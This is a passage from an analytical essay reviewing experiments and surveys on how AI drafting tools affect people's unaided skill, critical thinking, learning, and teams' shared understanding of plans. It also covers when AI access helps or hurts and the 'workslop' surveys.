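The studies had different people hand over different work, and they tested them after different intervals:

| Study | People | What the AI did | When they worked without it | Compared with people who hadn't used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | 91 patent lawyers who finished | Rewrote, added to and criticised drafts for three months | At the end of the three months | Seniors reviewed better, juniors about the same |
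| Minnesota Law | About 100 law students | Helped to summarise a legal rule | In the next tasks | Better analysis of the same rule |
| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | 2,238 adults online | Rewrote one cover letter | Minutes later and the next day | Better letters both times |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Explained or wrote, as each student chose | Immediately and a week later | Higher scores both times |
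| Fan and colleagues | 117 university students | Supported essay writing | At the end of the session | Better essays, no clear gain in knowledge |
| Customer-support rollout | 5,172 agents | Suggested replies | During outages over several months | Kept part of their gains |

The results depended mostly on what people delegated. Those who gained had usually received something from the AI that they could reuse without it, such as a model letter, a summary of the law, an explanation or a good answer to a common complaint. The high-school pupils who did worse in mathematics had let a chatbot supply answers, and the answer to one problem doesn't help with the next. A manager who has AI draft her plan gets an example of a well-made plan, which she can imitate, and also choices that suit only this year's circumstances. On this evidence, she should get better at presenting plans. Whether she gets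 worse at making the choices depends on whether she makes any while working with the draft.

The findings on experience are less consistent. Novices gained most from the customer-support assistant, and Lira and colleagues found that beginners and better writers benefited about equally. Only the patent study suggests that experienced people learn more, and its unaided task depended most on judgement. People can copy the structure of a good letter without knowing why it works, but to find the flaws in a patent application they have to know what can go wrong. Reviewing a strategy paper is closer to the patent task, so the gap between juniors and seniors is worth taking seriously, even though the evidence for it comes from so few people.

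The longest planned gap between using AI and taking an unaided test was one week, in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. The patent lawyers had used the tool for three months, but they had four hours for the last drafting task and the unaided one together, so the AI group had barely stopped using it. These experiments would miss a slow loss of unaided skill, or a recovery that takes a few weeks as people get back into the habit of working alone.

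They also included few people who had learned their trade with AI. Anyone with seven years' experience when the patent study ended in early 2026 had started before ChatGPT existed. Like the first operators of Bainbridge's automated plants, these seniors had learned their skills without the machine. Many of the juniors also had a few years of ordinary practice. Cline's argument is about the people who come after them. The first lawyers who have had AI since their first week will not reach seven years' experience until about 2030.

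## When the AI enters the work and what it asks first

Law firms can't wait until 2030 to decide how their recruits should use AI, and some critics and defenders already agree on a compromise. Fourie would let people delegate the wording once they have stated the problem themselves, and Martin tells lawyers to ask a model for competing framings before they ask for a draft. On this view, AI drafting does harm when the draft arrives too early or when the tool supplies it without making the user decide anything, and researchers have tested both possibilities.

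The idea that software should make people think first predates today's chatbots. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it in the nutrition experiment that Fourie describes, using features called "cognitive forcing functions". People disliked these features, but the features were better than explanations at stopping them from accepting wrong recommendations. The features also helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard, more than they helped others, so they gave the least help to the people most likely to need it.

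The AI in that experiment gave people a recommendation to judge, but someone writing a plan has to work out what to consider as well as weigh it.

### Ten minutes or thirty

Fourie proposed a test in which some people get AI first and others only after their own attempt. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran a similar test in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They recruited 393 people online in the United States and asked each to act as a city councillor. In the scenario, a company that has contaminated the town's water offers to deal with the problem if the city drops its lawsuits and any future claims. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept, using seven documents that partly conflicted. These included a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and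 an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

The researchers gave people either 10 or 30 minutes, after a trial run without a limit had taken people about 20. They also varied when a chatbot loaded with all the documents was available: only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, throughout, or never. An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each document it cited and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost a point for each fabrication, repetition or writing error. Afterwards, participants summarised from memory the main idea of as many documents as they could. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer.

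| | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Documents recalled, of 7, 10 minutes | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Documents recalled, of 7, 30 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The pattern reverses when people have more time, but many of the differences between groups could be due to chance. With 10 minutes, both groups that had AI from the start scored statistically significantly higher than the group that got it late, but neither scored significantly higher than the group without AI. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The paper's abstract says that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time, which is a stronger claim than these comparisons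 support.

A firmer result is that extra time helped people who began alone much more. An additional 20 minutes raised scores by 3.9 points for those who got AI late and 3.0 for those without it, compared with 1.2 for those who had it throughout and an unreliable 0.7 for those who had it early. In a rough calculation that combines the groups, the two that started with AI were about 1.2 points behind the two that started alone at 30 minutes. The margin of error was about 0.8, so the disadvantage is probably real but could be small.

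The recall results support this only in part. With 30 minutes, people who had AI throughout remembered reliably less than people without it, and the early group's deficit fell just short of significance. But when participants judged whether eight statements about the documents were true, all four groups got between 55% and 59% right. On this evidence, AI affected what people could recall unprompted more than what they could recognise.

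The cleanest test of order compares the early and late groups at 30 minutes. Both had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked without it for 20, but the early group scored 4.5 and the late group 5.8. That gap isn't reliable by itself either, but there is a possible explanation in the logs. Most people who had AI from the start asked it to summarise or clarify the documents, not to write the essay. Given 20 more minutes, they came up with almost no additional arguments that the chatbot hadn't already mentioned, whereas people who began alone came up with about two more. People with AI throughout also opened fewer documents while writing than people without it (2.4 against 3.6). Zhi and colleagues think the first summaries anchored them, as Martin says a first draft anchors a lawyer.

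Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments from it but included 4.4 in their essays. No group averaged more than 5.3, so copying out everything the chatbot said would have produced more valid arguments than any group's average. The scoring rewards a long list of arguments and doesn't assess the decision. The experiment therefore suggests that early AI use narrows what people contribute, but it doesn't show that the document would be worse if the AI wrote all of it.

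Among people who had 30 minutes, those without AI wrote the most one-sided essays. Those who got the chatbot for the last 10 minutes wrote reliably more balanced essays with just as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the offer until then, and in those final minutes they added about two arguments in its favour, all of which the chatbot had also made. One participant described deciding, writing the essay and then asking the chatbot for pros and cons "to strengthen my argument". Late access gives readers a more balanced essay, but it may come too late to change the writer's mind.

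Other experiments on the order of work support the same conclusion. Zhi and colleagues cite two. In one, writers who had AI throughout produced less original ideas than those who got it only for the second half. In the other, explanations from a model helped people learn mathematics most if they had tried the problem first. Kewenig and colleagues cite a third, in which students who had to think of ideas before consulting a chatbot did no better at the time but gained most on a later task without it. The Minnesota law students seem to be an exception, because they used AI first and then did better alone. But one reader suspected they were short of time, which would make them similar to the 10-minute groups.

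How much this matters in an office depends on how often people have time to think. An analyst who learns at four o'clock that the minister wants a brief by five will probably do better with AI from the start. But the habit of starting with AI, once formed under deadlines, may carry over to weeks when there is time to think, though nobody has tested this.

### Goals and steps before the draft

Few people will work unaided for the first 20 minutes when an assistant is one click away. A tool could instead get them thinking by asking for something before it writes. Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this with 297 people in the United States, recruited online, who each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3. One brief recommended whether a city should adopt a four-day week for its employees, and the other advised a consulting firm's client on launching hybrid work. Half of the participants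 started with the first brief and half with the second.

For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen people used an assistant that showed two extra panels after they typed a request and before the model wrote a draft. The first panel asked for the message, the reader, the effect they wanted on that reader, the main objective and the depth. The second suggested analytical approaches, a structure and points to consider. The model generated the options in the panels from each person's request, and people could accept, edit or replace them. The other 144 people used the same assistant without the panels. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

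People who had the panels wrote briefs that were better by 0.29 standard deviations. They were still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations on the second brief, which they wrote without the panels. Both effects are small.

| | First brief, with panels | First brief, plain chat | Second brief, after panels | Second brief, never had panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
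| Mental load, 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Named a topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the quality of each brief from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, such as clarity of recommendation and feasibility. The average gap on the first brief was 0.09 points. To check the AI judge, the researchers paid people to rate a sample of the briefs, and on 107 of them the human and AI scores correlated moderately (0.66). The human raters found a bigger advantage, about 0.4 points on both briefs and about a full point on feasibility. But they read the briefs with their formatting, and briefs written with the panels had more headings. The AI judge read plain text, because the researchers had noticed in an early round that headings affected its scores. It found no reliable difference on the same 107 briefs, though its estimates were in the same direction. The panels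 probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

The researchers did not preregister the experiment, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan before collecting the data. After a first look, they changed how the judge read the briefs, a choice that a published plan would have settled in advance. The change probably made the panels look less useful, so it isn't grounds for suspicion, but readers can't tell what other choices the researchers considered.

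The panels may also have improved the first briefs without any extra thinking. They passed people's answers to the model, and a model with fuller instructions writes a better brief even if the person only clicked on the first option each time. Any advantage in the second brief, though, had to come from something people carried over, which seems to have been a way of prompting. Their requests scored 14.4 out of 39 for clear goals and defined steps, against 11.1 for people who had never seen the panels. That skill is useful, but it is different from understanding the brief the model returns.

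The recall test, which was meant to measure engagement with the work, is the weakest part of the study. Three days later, the researchers asked participants what topic each brief had been about, and only 159 people, about half, answered. The two groups dropped out at the same rate, and the advantage remained when the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. But people who had written better first briefs were more likely to return for the recall test, and the estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

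The scoring was also very lenient. An answer counted if it named either of the two topics, so somebody who remembered only the first brief and gave its topic twice would apparently have scored on both. That could produce an advantage on the second brief without any better memory of it. On the first brief, people with panels had spent 11 more minutes on the subject. The poor recall across all users stands out more. Three days after submitting their first brief, more than half of the plain-chat users who replied couldn't name its topic.

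Both groups used AI throughout, so the experiment can't show what people would have learned or produced by drafting without it. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which designers whose AI asked questions thought more about how to frame the problem, and produced more practical solutions, than designers working unaided. The Microsoft experiment also had no group that got a fixed list of questions. A written questionnaire worked as well as an AI coach for people setting career goals, so five questions on paper might work as well as the panels.

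### Making people take a position first

A person can answer a panel's questions without committing to anything. The experiment by Su and colleagues was stricter, requiring some people to state a position and an argument before the assistant would write for them. Software read their essays as they wrote, and a ring on the screen filled up as they got closer to meeting this requirement. Until then the assistant worked in a guiding mode, discussing the sources and the draft but not writing the essay. Of the three other groups, one could get text immediately, one only had to wait for it, and one had no AI.

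| | No AI | Text on request | Text after taking a position | Text after a matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes checking passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Requests to the assistant | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied word for word from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |

The people who had to take a position to unlock the assistant checked the passages faster, and forming a view first seemed to explain why. The group without AI makes that explanation harder to believe. They also had to form a view to write, yet they took about as long over the checking as people who could get text on request. Perhaps arguing a position while discussing the sources with the assistant helped. The group that took a position first sent the most requests, and 81% of those requests went to the guiding mode.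 The researchers planned to compare this group only with the other AI users, so the comparison with unaided writers is suggestive at best.

The speed didn't come with better judgement overall. All four groups judged between 62% and 66% of the passages correctly. When people who had taken a position spotted an error, they identified its type correctly more often than people with text on request did (90% against 78%). But across all the flawed passages, including those where people missed the error, the two groups fully diagnosed 44% and 38%, which was not a reliable difference.

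The group with the matched delay shows that making people wait doesn't make them think. When the writing function opened for 60 people in this group, 38 had not yet written a position with an argument, and 16 had written nothing. However, the group is a weak comparison because the researchers recruited it later instead of assigning people to it at random, and because a faulty timer meant that 14 people never got the function.

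Nobody graded the essays for quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether taking a position first improved them. But people who had to take a position first included fewer counterarguments than people who could get AI text from the start, which hints at the same drawback that appeared in the water-contamination essays. Committing to a view early may help a writer resist the model's framing but also make her less willing to look for arguments against it.

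These results suggest that the charity director who must cut £60,000 should choose her routine by her deadline. If her trustees meet in an hour, she should probably start with the model. If she has a week, she should first write a few lines saying what she would cut and why, then use the model to make the case for the programme she has decided to cut, because people who work alone tend to become one-sided. A tool that prompted her for her readers and objectives could still leave her with a better-organised 15% cut to everything, since she could enter "protect our mission" as her objective. A tool that held back the draft until she took a position would come closer to making her choose, but she could still write "cut everything by 15%, because that is fair". Neither would prompt her to say which of her two promises to donors she is willing to break, and the experiments didn't test a question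 like that.

### Outlines and meters

A lighter option is to give writers less finished help. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people read an O. Henry story about two friends who agree to meet again after 20 years. Each person wrote one piece with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for an analysis of one friend's decision and a five-point outline for a rewrite of the final scene. The researchers measured how closely each piece resembled the suggestion. Because any two texts about the same story will overlap, they used the pieces by people who hadn't seen the suggestion as a baseline.

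People who saw the complete answer wrote pieces that were closer to it in vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. Those who saw the outline wrote pieces that were closer to it only in tone. This fits the view that an outline leaves writers more room, but the task also differed between the two kinds of help, and any suggestion might influence people less when they are rewriting a scene. The similarity measure also can't detect an argument that a writer borrowed and reworded. Of the 37 people who said they had used a suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned wording.

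Welzel and Vincent went on to build an editor that shows writers how much they are borrowing from AI as they write. The writer pastes in the AI's text, and bars at the side rise as her draft gets closer to it. Only four students tried it, thinking aloud. One tried to push the bars down, and another concluded from them, "I could rely more on it". The bars can show a writer that she has borrowed more than she thought, which could help with the misplaced memories that Zindulka and colleagues found. But a writer can also lower the bars by swapping in synonyms, and so learn to disguise the AI's text.

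### The version people like

All of these designs face the practical difficulty that people tend to prefer the version that makes them think less. In the Microsoft experiment, people who had the panels wrote better briefs but rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt slightly less in control. They also felt more rushed and more frustrated. None of that extra strain lasted into the second brief, so it came from using the panels.

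In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make people examine an AI's proposed plan before the AI helps them write. Kewenig and colleagues report that the version that most reduced overreliance was different from the one people found most helpful.

The mismatch also appears outside writing. Students in classes that make them work through problems learn more than students in lectures but feel they have learned less. Experienced programmers in one experiment believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the water-contamination experiment, groups with quite different scores rated their own critical thinking almost the same. People notice the effort a tool demands immediately, but its benefit often shows only in comparison with someone who used a different tool, and most users never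 see that comparison.

The Microsoft researchers offered a £20 bonus for each of the five best versions of each brief, but 119 of the 297 people still pasted the task's own wording into the chat as a prompt for their second brief. People who had used the panels did this only modestly less often than the others (37% against 44%). Those who pasted the wording delegated the statement of the problem along with the writing, which is the combination Fourie warns against.

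Some of the complaints were reasonable, however. Participants said that it was hard to specify everything at the start in a short time, that they lacked the expertise to choose between goals, and that they wanted more control when revising, such as a way to lock sentences they liked. Kewenig and colleagues suggest spreading the questions throughout the work and explaining why the tool asks them. A person may find it easier to say what she wants after reading a first paragraph she dislikes than before anything is written.

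The experiment by Su and colleagues gives some reason to think that people will put up with a demanding tool. Participants who had to take a position reported more effort than those who could get text immediately (5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but they were not detectably more frustrated. They felt as much ownership of their essays and were as satisfied with them. Of the 98 who unlocked the writing function, 52 never used it. The difference from the panels may be that this tool let people start writing and helped them as they went, instead of presenting a form to fill in first.

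But these participants could not choose their assistant. Each saw one version, and the researchers blocked copying and pasting between the study and other windows, so nobody could paste in an essay from another chatbot. At work, an employee who finds the company's tool slow can open a different one. Employers may not insist on the slower tool either. An employer that asked staff which of the two assistants was more helpful would have bought the one without the panels. If an employer lets each person choose, those who pick the demanding version will tend to be people who enjoy thinking hard, and they would probably have thought the plan through anyway.

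## What machine-drafted plans do to the groups that share them

Whichever assistant an employee chooses, colleagues usually have to work with the plan it drafts. The heads of the lunch club, the debt-advice service and the mentoring scheme have to carry out the charity director's plan, and her trustees have to defend it to donors. In the experiments on claim 4, that decisions and later action suffer, people decided and acted alone. For a group, the claim is that colleagues who receive a machine-written plan will have less of a shared understanding of it, or be less committed to it, than colleagues who worked one out together.

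### How a draft becomes a shared plan

Most people who use a plan wrote none of it, with or without AI, but many of them discussed it, and those discussions changed the text. Spee and Jarzabkowski (2011), in *Strategic planning as communicative process*, describe planning as a cycle. People discuss the current draft and reveal how they interpret it, someone revises the text, and the next discussion starts from the new version. Over many rounds, their interpretations converge on a final plan.

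Spee's 2009 doctoral thesis, which has the same title, follows a British university for ten months, from the first planning meeting to the finished plan. Spee made 25 observations, held 76 interviews and collected ten versions of the document. The content became more specific as people amended it and came to reflect terms they had agreed on. At the charity, the programme heads could all accept "we will protect the work that matters most" at a first meeting because each thinks it means her programme, but they wouldn't accept it at a second meeting if someone asked which work that was.

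Planning together can cause conflict. Jarzabkowski and Balogun (2009), in *The Practice and Process of Delivering Integration through Strategic Planning*, studied a multinational that wanted a common strategy across Europe. They argue that shared goals come from negotiation and compromise between people with different interests, not simply from bringing them together. The more powerful business units resisted the planning process and tried to change it, while the weaker ones felt more included and accepted a subordinate role. A programme head who loses the argument still learns what the others care about, and Jarzabkowski and Balogun cite research in which taking part in strategy-making improved performance even when the participants never reached a consensus.

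Each of these studies follows a single organisation. They show how people reached a shared plan, but not whether the organisation did better than it would have if its chief executive had written the plan alone.

The closest precedent for AI drafting is PowerPoint, which people evidently used to produce documents without much thought long before AI. According to Monocle's *Are we too reliant on PowerPoint?* (2010), Sarah Kaplan of the University of Toronto spent eight months in 2002 at a telecommunications company, sitting in on more than 30 meetings and conducting more than 80 interviews. Managers there asked colleagues for a slide on a topic instead of an analysis, and disagreed with "charts" instead of ideas. The Royal Gazette's *PowerPoint?* adds that a project leader said months of changes to one proposal had changed only its format.

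In *Strategy and PowerPoint* (2011), Kaplan reports that the software helped people collaborate, because they could share, recombine and adjust slides while the ideas were still changing. It also helped them draw boundaries, because whoever owned a document could include or exclude particular slides and people. Kaplan does not call the software good or bad for strategy. The university's summary, *Love it or hate it, PowerPoint shapes strategy-making, says new paper* (2010), reports that people who held the deck gained power and those who were bad with the software lost status.

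Shared understanding depends more on the rounds of discussion than on who wrote the first version, and a machine-written draft can go through the same rounds. If the director sends round the even 15% cut as a first version and the programme heads criticise it, they will learn much of what they would have learned from a draft of her own. They won't if she sends it as the final plan, but that is also true of a plan she wrote by herself.

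AI makes it easier to draft a plan without consulting colleagues. Ordinarily the director would have to ask the head of debt advice what the council's service can absorb, and would hear some objections along with the answer. A model can write a plausible paragraph on the subject without that conversation. In interviews for Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues' *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), some Microsoft employees said that AI let them get further on their own, but that they sometimes drifted from the team's shared understanding and had to check in deliberately.

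### One person with AI, or two people

An experiment at Procter & Gamble suggests how tempting it is to work without a colleague when AI is available. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals to develop a product idea either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development.

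Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced proposals 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better and pairs with AI 0.39 better. One person with AI therefore roughly matched two people without it. The AI also replaced some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Researchers without it tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it.

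The experiment assessed only the proposals and did not track whether colleagues understood them or put them into practice. When two people from different departments write a proposal together, both can explain it and argue for it in their own department. An employee who writes an equally good one with AI still has to persuade the other department. A balanced proposal may hide this lack of agreement, since a reader could assume that someone from research had approved the technical part.

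AI might also help a divided group agree. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann in which 1,500 people made economic decisions after chatting with a language model. The model's replies tended to match what people wanted to hear, yet the choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions moved closer together. Accuracy also improved on questions with a right answer. But these people decided separately and never had to work together afterwards. If the charity's three programme heads each consulted a model and arrived at the same cut, they would agree without knowing what the others had given up.

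Little of the research follows real teams. Riva and colleagues note that most studies measure individuals over minutes to weeks, and that researchers mostly infer the effects on organisations. One exception they review is Wiesenfeld and Kellogg's long-running case study of a healthcare system. Generative AI helped the organisation find, create and pass on knowledge, but only where it also had suitable structures, processes and skills. The study covers AI adoption in general, not strategy meetings.

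To test claim 4 for groups, researchers could give some management teams a machine-written draft to discuss and others a draft written by one of their members. A month later, they could separately ask each manager what the plan's first priority was and what the team would drop if money ran short. The number of matching answers within each team would measure shared understanding much better than a grade for the document.

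### When everyone asks the same model

A discussion is worth having only if people bring different ideas to it. Riva and colleagues summarise an early experiment on whether AI reduces that variety, in which Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4, and 600 others judge them. The AI ideas made individual stories more creative, which gave each writer a good reason to use them, but they also made the stories more alike.

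Jo and Raghavan later tested a remedy, in another experiment that Riva and colleagues review. When they rewarded writers for originality, the writers copied fewer of the AI's suggestions word for word and their texts became more diverse, though still less diverse than unassisted writing. Both experiments were about creative writing, where being different is valuable in itself, whereas a plan that differs from everybody else's may be worse.

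Similar plans would do a planning group the most harm if its members mistook the similarity for independent agreement. Suppose all three programme heads ask the same model how to save £60,000, and all three propose an even cut. The trustees might treat this as three opinions when it is closer to one. But the heads have different interests, and one who tells the model to defend her own programme will get a different plan from her colleagues'. The risk is probably greatest when people give the model little information or direction. A chair who wants variety could ask each head for an option she expects nobody else to bring, which is roughly what Jo and Raghavan paid their writers to do.

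### What a polished plan used to tell its readers

Readers who can't watch someone think have to judge by the result. Good prose used to be some evidence of thought because it took effort to write. Economists call something like this a signal, which works only if people who lack the quality it is supposed to reveal find it harder to produce.

A hypothetical example shows how AI drafting can make good writing a less reliable sign of careful thinking. Suppose a board receives 100 plans, 50 of which were carefully thought through. Of those 50, 45 read well, as do 15 of the other 50. The board sees 60 polished plans, and 45 of them, or 75%, were carefully thought through. Now suppose everyone uses a model and all 100 plans read well, but still only 50 were carefully thought through. A polished plan then has a 50% chance of having careful thinking behind it, the same as a plan picked at random.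 The board also loses a useful warning, because in the first case 35 of the 40 clumsy plans had not been carefully thought through.

The Groningen experiment suggests that the real signal was probably weaker than in this example, so boards may be losing a clue they had always trusted too much.

ComplexDiscovery's *The great prompter has a plan for everything*, a trade article written with AI assistance, applies the argument to business plans and advises managers to evaluate planners instead of plans. It suggests asking an author to defend the three riskiest assumptions with the document closed, or changing one thing, such as a delivery date, to see whether the team can reason about the change or has to go back to the model. The article offers no evidence that this works, but the chair's question about losing another £20,000 is a test of the same kind.

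Readers can also become too suspicious. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors who knew whether an employee had used AI decided whether to trust the employee's report. They weren't judging the quality of the work. They trusted the employee 68% of the time when the employee hadn't used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had. Some suspicion is reasonable, since Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. But such a large drop in trust gives careful people a reason to hide their use of AI, and then readers can't tell them from careless ones.

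Some workers already disguise their use of AI. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes one who edits AI-written reports before sending them, removing filler and words they wouldn't use, and sometimes adds a grammatical mistake "just so that my colleagues know I'm human". If enough people do this, mistakes will also stop being evidence of a human author.

In the Microsoft study, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 employees, and about 990 of them described what they expect from a co-worker who shares AI-supported work. About 64% said the sender should read and check the work first, and 22% said the sender should understand it well enough to explain and answer for it. About 15% said they look for signs of neglect, such as stock phrases or unreviewed output. Only 12% wanted senders to say they had used AI, and 5% objected to special disclosure or thought people should be using AI anyway. One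 employee asked of unreviewed work, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?"

These people work for a company that sells AI, so they probably see more machine-written text than most office workers do. They were also answering an open question, and someone who didn't mention disclosure may still want it. Even so, far more of them mentioned checking and understanding than mentioned the use of AI itself. A label saying that a plan is AI-generated and needs verifying would not satisfy them, and several complained that such labels leave the checking to the reader.

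### The workslop surveys

In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (September 2025), Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't help the person who receives it. The researchers, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, surveyed 1,150 American desk workers. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), about 40% had received workslop in the past month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. About half of those surveyed thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability.

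The researchers put the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee and more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop. If it applied to all 10,000, the total would be more than $22 million a year.

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out a more basic problem: the survey covered work that people believed to be AI-generated and found unhelpful, low in quality or lacking in effort. It didn't measure how much time they had always spent on bad work by humans, or how much good AI-assisted work they had received. A colleague who now sends a long, empty AI-generated memo may previously have sent a short, empty one. The survey shows that many people are annoyed by what they receive, but not that AI has made them less productive overall.

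BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the finding: its page *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* presents the company's own platform as a way to reduce the problem. The published figures aren't entirely consistent either. Another BetterUp page gives the sample as 1,004 people. Axios reported that 18% of AI users admitted sending workslop, whereas the follow-up article, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026) by Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, reports that 53% of respondents did so "at least some of the time". The higher figure may include people who send it only occasionally, but the gap makes both numbers hard to rely on.

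The follow-up blames management more than lazy employees. In the same survey, 41% said their leaders encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. People who trusted their team produced 61% less workslop. The article says trust "reduced" it, but a single survey can't show that, because receiving bad work also makes people trust their colleagues less. BetterUp's *Workslop* page for Canadian leaders describes a larger survey by the same partners, which had reached nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain by March 2026. In Canada, 44% of desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it. The complaint is evidently common outside the United States, though these surveys share the limits of the first one.

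None of these surveys measured whether teams understood their plans, and workslop includes emails and code as well as strategy papers. Niederhoffer's argument in RNZ's *What is workslop?* is the most relevant to planning. She argues that people writing for colleagues have to work out what their readers already know and what only the writer knows. If the director wrote to the head of the mentoring scheme herself, she would have to imagine how a 15% cut would look to that person, and might realise that it means turning away six teenagers. A model can adjust the tone for that reader without the director having considered the reader at all.

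### A draft that starts the argument

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that many plans never get discussed because nobody has time to write a first version. A rough AI draft can give the group something to disagree with the same day. Even a bad draft could help a group find out what it wants, as it did for some of Wei and colleagues' respondents.

Drafting tools can also bring more people into planning. Kaplan told Monocle that professional-looking charts had once taken a lot of work, often by designers, and that perhaps only senior staff could commission them. PowerPoint let anyone contribute a slide, but it also created a new barrier. One manager at the company she studied couldn't move his project forward because he hadn't mastered the software. Generative AI lowers that barrier. The head of the mentoring scheme may know more about care leavers than anyone on the board but never have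 written a strategy paper. With a model's help, she could turn her notes into a two-page alternative to the director's plan. Giving the trustees two plans to choose between would do more to expose the conflict between the charity's promises to donors than a single plan from the director, whoever wrote it.

The same ease makes more work for whoever has to respond. ComplexDiscovery gives the example of a sales director who generates a marketing launch plan and circulates it as the organisation's own. The head of marketing must then accept a plan not based on experience or use up goodwill rebutting 14 confidently written pages. Answering a plan that took minutes to generate might take her a day. An outsider's draft therefore helps the group most when it is short and its author presents it as a proposal.

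A few of the Microsoft respondents (17 people) described a way to do that. They were happy to receive rough AI output if the sender said what it was for and how finished it was, as in "this is a vibe-coded prototype, what do you think?" Hand-written first drafts didn't need this explanation, because colleagues could see from their roughness that they could still change things. A generated plan looks finished from the start, so the director would have to tell the programme heads that it isn't.

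People still have to attend meetings and argue. *The Fabricated Front* describes how AI note-takers can reduce attendance at meetings, leaving fewer people to challenge the AI's account of what the group decided. The Microsoft respondents gave conflict management and consensus building fairly low priority when they rated the qualities of a good co-worker. Some of the study's participants also expected that ordinary disagreement from a colleague might start to feel rude as AI becomes more agreeable.
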